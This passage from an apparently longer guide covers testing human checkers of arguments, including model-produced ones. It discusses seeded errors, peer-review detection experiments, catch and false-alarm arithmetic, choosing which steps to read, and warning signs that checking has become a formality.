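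Errors can still get in where a result passes from one check to another. The survey's 9 million cubic metres might include 500,000 that lie below the lowest outlet pipe, where the town can't reach them. The survey and the subtraction would both be correct, but the town could use only 3.7 million cubic metres. The author should write down exactly what each number or term means when it moves between parts, including its units, and a person should compare the wording on both sides, just as they would compare a formal statement with the original question.

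### Testing a check with seeded errors

As long as every argument is sound, a careful checker and one who approves everything get similar results. Seeded errors tell them apart:

1. Collect arguments that resemble the real ones in subject, length and layout, and that experts agree are sound.
2. Leave about half of them alone, and plant one error of a known kind in each of the others.
3. Give the list of errors to someone who isn't doing the checking, and mix the arguments into ordinary work.
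4. For each argument, record the checker's verdict, the step they object to and the time they take.
5. Work out the catch rate for each kind of error, and the false alarm rate from the sound arguments.

The errors should include some that the chosen format doesn't expose well:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 5 × 9 = 36 |
| Misread question | Treating a six-inch square tile as half a square foot |
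| Missing condition | Leaving "in lowest terms" out of the √2 proof |
| Wrong formal statement | Typing a > c instead of a < c |
| Evidence counted twice | Treating a copied newspaper story as a separate report |
| Source that doesn't support the claim | Citing the number of housings cast as the number finished |
| Shifting term | Using "delivery" for leaving the factory in one step and for arrival in another |

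Recording the step matters because a checker can reject a wrong argument for a bad reason. The sound arguments matter just as much, but Zhou and colleagues used too few to measure false alarms well.

Hiding the errors well takes care. Schroter, Black and colleagues sent altered versions of published papers to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). Some reviewers found the originals in literature searches, realized someone had tampered with the text, and looked harder for mistakes. Using unpublished arguments avoids this problem. It also helps to have the same person or model rewrite both the sound and the altered arguments, so that a change of style doesn't reveal the errors.

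Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so a team should also save the flawed arguments it finds in real work and use them in later tests, with corrected versions as the sound arguments.

Small tests give only rough estimates of how many errors a checker catches. If a checker catches 15 of 20 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. With 75 of 100, the range narrows to 65–83%. Even a checker who catches all 20 might miss as many as 14% of such errors in the long run. A team would need about 170 seeded arguments for each method to have an 80% chance of telling a 74% catch rate from an 86% one. A small test can still show that a check is failing badly.

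### How experts do on long texts

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers this way since the 1990s. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, put eight weaknesses into it with the authors' consent, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number significantly.

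Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes a similar test at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Its editors invented a migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. One error was that the researchers flipped a coin at midnight to decide the next day's treatment. The editors had told reviewers two months earlier that the journal would assess their work, but not how or when.

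In the largest of these experiments, the *BMJ* trial by Schroter and colleagues, about 600 reviewers agreed to check three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues later analysed which of these errors the reviewers found (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008).

| Test | Major errors or weaknesses planted | Share reported by the average reviewer |
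|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 10 | 32% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 33% |

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial did badly even though they didn't rush. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that untrained reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on each paper and trained reviewers spent 117.

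But the percentages understate what reviewers noticed, because they count only the errors reviewers wrote down. One reviewer in a *BMJ* test with eight errors explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper was plainly unpublishable, so they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. A checker deciding whether to trust a conclusion can reasonably stop at the first fatal flaw, but one repairing the argument needs to find them all, so the test instructions should specify which task the checker has.

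The reviewers were better at judging the papers overall than at listing their errors. Only 15 of the 203 people who reviewed the invented migraine trial recommended accepting it, though some of the others may have asked for revisions instead of rejecting it. Boudreau argues from this and other experiments that peer review is fairly good at filtering out unacceptable work. The *BMJ* results are less reassuring. On the first paper, 58% to 70% of reviewers recommended rejection, depending on whether they went on to review another, so roughly a third did not reject a paper with nine major errors. In all three papers, the treatment groups had been chosen in a biased way. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed this, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't.

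Training helped a little. On the paper that came two to three months after training, reviewers who had attended a one-day workshop or studied at home reported about three major errors, compared with 2.1 for untrained reviewers. About six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The home-study group still recommended rejection much more often than the untrained group (91% versus 74%). It is unclear whether they had become better judges or only harsher ones, because every paper in the trial deserved rejection. Cochrane reviewed 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

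Checkers may also be less careful with conclusions they like. In a 1977 experiment described by Boudreau, Michael Mahoney gave reviewers versions of one paper with the same methods but different results, and planted a contradiction in it. About 31% noticed the contradiction when the results supported the paper's hypothesis, and about 71% when they didn't. Mahoney had only 67 reviews across five versions, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, the experiment is a good reason to plant some errors in arguments for conclusions the checker hopes are true.

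Mathematicians do better, at least at spotting clear mistakes in short proofs. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs. Only the mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes. Both groups looked at the formulas for about the same time, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where most of the logic is. They also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, probably to work out why one followed from the other.

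The mathematicians disagreed on the other three proofs, splitting six to six on one. A mathematician who discussed that proof thought it would probably work but couldn't tell which definitions it started from. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had given four of the same proofs to eight mathematicians, who were unanimous on only two. He then gave them up to 45 minutes for four harder arguments, about as difficult as those in an advanced undergraduate course. Five of the eight had time for only two, which suggests how slow careful reading is.

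Larger studies have since confirmed that experts disagree about some proofs. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians about a single calculus proof and found substantial disagreement. Those who had accepted the proof usually still accepted it after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. Mathematicians disagreed mostly about unusual and controversial methods, such as drawing conclusions from a picture. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found that mathematicians also broadly agree on how to explain what they mean by a proof.

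Errors planted to test a checker should be mistakes that no expert would defend. If the planted error is a gap that half of mathematicians would allow, the catch rate will partly measure how strict the checker is. When two checkers disagree about a real argument, a third person should assess the objection, because the checker who approved the argument may not reconsider.

### What the rates mean for the conclusions that pass

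Suppose a model produces 1,000 conclusions and 100 of them are wrong. A reader who catches 74% of the wrong ones and falsely rejects 15% of the right ones would accept 26 wrong conclusions and 765 right ones, so 3.3% of the accepted conclusions would be wrong. If the reader caught 86% of the wrong ones instead, 14 of the 779 accepted conclusions (1.8%) would be wrong.

These figures are illustrative. The 15% is made up. The 74% and 86% are close to the accuracy scores for plain text and graphs in Zhou and colleagues' study, but those scores aren't true catch rates.

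In general, if w is the share of conclusions that are wrong before the check, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of passed conclusions that are wrong is

w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

The result depends heavily on w. Here it is for the same two readers, still with a false alarm rate of 15%:

| Wrong before the check | Wrong among those passed, 74% catch rate | Wrong among those passed, 86% catch rate |
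|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 23% | 14% |

A check that works well on questions that are easy for a model can let through many more errors on hard ones, even if the reader catches the same share of errors, because the model makes more of them.

False alarms have little effect on how much to trust a conclusion that passes. Cutting their rate from 15% to 5% would lower the 3.3% only to 3.0%. But false alarms waste a lot of work. The reader with the 74% catch rate rejects 209 conclusions, 135 of which are right. People who learn that most rejections are mistaken may start to overrule correct ones too.

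### Choosing which steps to read

When there isn't time to read a whole argument, a random sample of steps may seem like a fair substitute. Suppose an argument has N steps, b of them are bad, and the reader checks k at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad step is

1 − C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If there is a single bad step, the formula simplifies to k/N, so reading 20 steps out of 200 finds it 10% of the time. With five bad steps, the chance is 41%. Both figures assume that the reader recognizes a bad step on reaching it. A reader who does so 74% of the time would find a single bad step only about 7% of the time.

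Random samples are useful for estimating how often a model makes mistakes across many arguments. To decide whether one particular argument is sound, it is better to choose steps by how much rests on them:

1. Set aside the steps that the conclusion doesn't depend on. If only 60 of the 200 matter, a random 20 of those have a 33% chance of including a single fatal error.
2. Start with the steps that every route to the conclusion passes through. An error in one of several independent lines of support does less harm.
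3. Among those, look for claims where a small change would reverse the result, such as the reservoir's 4.2 million cubic metres against a reserve of 4 million.
4. Keep a few random choices, so that nobody can predict which steps will go unread. This matters most if developers train a model against the check.

This ranking is less useful for a mathematical proof in which every step is necessary, because an error in any step breaks the proof. For such a proof, the reader can start with the steps most likely to be wrong, such as new ones or those the author calls obvious. The ranking also relies on an accurate list of which steps depend on which, so it is worth testing a few of those dependencies before setting any step aside.

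### When a check has become a formality

A long run of approvals is one warning sign that the check is failing. The illustrative reader with the 74% catch rate rejects about 21% of conclusions, so 20 approvals in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. The model could also have improved, and seeding a few errors will show which explanation is right. Boudreau recounts an extreme case of failed checking. In 2013, the science journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fabricated cancer paper with elementary flaws to 304 open-access journals, and at least 157 accepted it.

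Reading times that keep shrinking are another sign, though people also get faster with practice. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers spent less time on the third paper than on either of the others, yet the average number of errors they reported went up. Part of that rise may have come from weaker reviewers leaving. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.1 of its major errors on average, compared with 2.7 for those who stayed. A team that tracks its own reading times should therefore compare the same people over time. It can also set a minimum plausible reading time. At ten seconds a step, reading 200 steps takes about 33 minutes, so someone who approves them all in five minutes can't have read them all.

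Checkers may also trust a tidy layout. Weber cites a 1989 study by Martin and Harel, in which trainee primary school teachers accepted flawed proofs in the traditional two-column format and rejected valid ones written as paragraphs. AI models can produce neat numbered steps for any argument, so neatness is no evidence that the reasoning is right. To test for this, a team can plant the same error in a tidy and an untidy version of an argument and give each to different checkers. If the tidy version passes more often, the layout is probably making checkers less careful.
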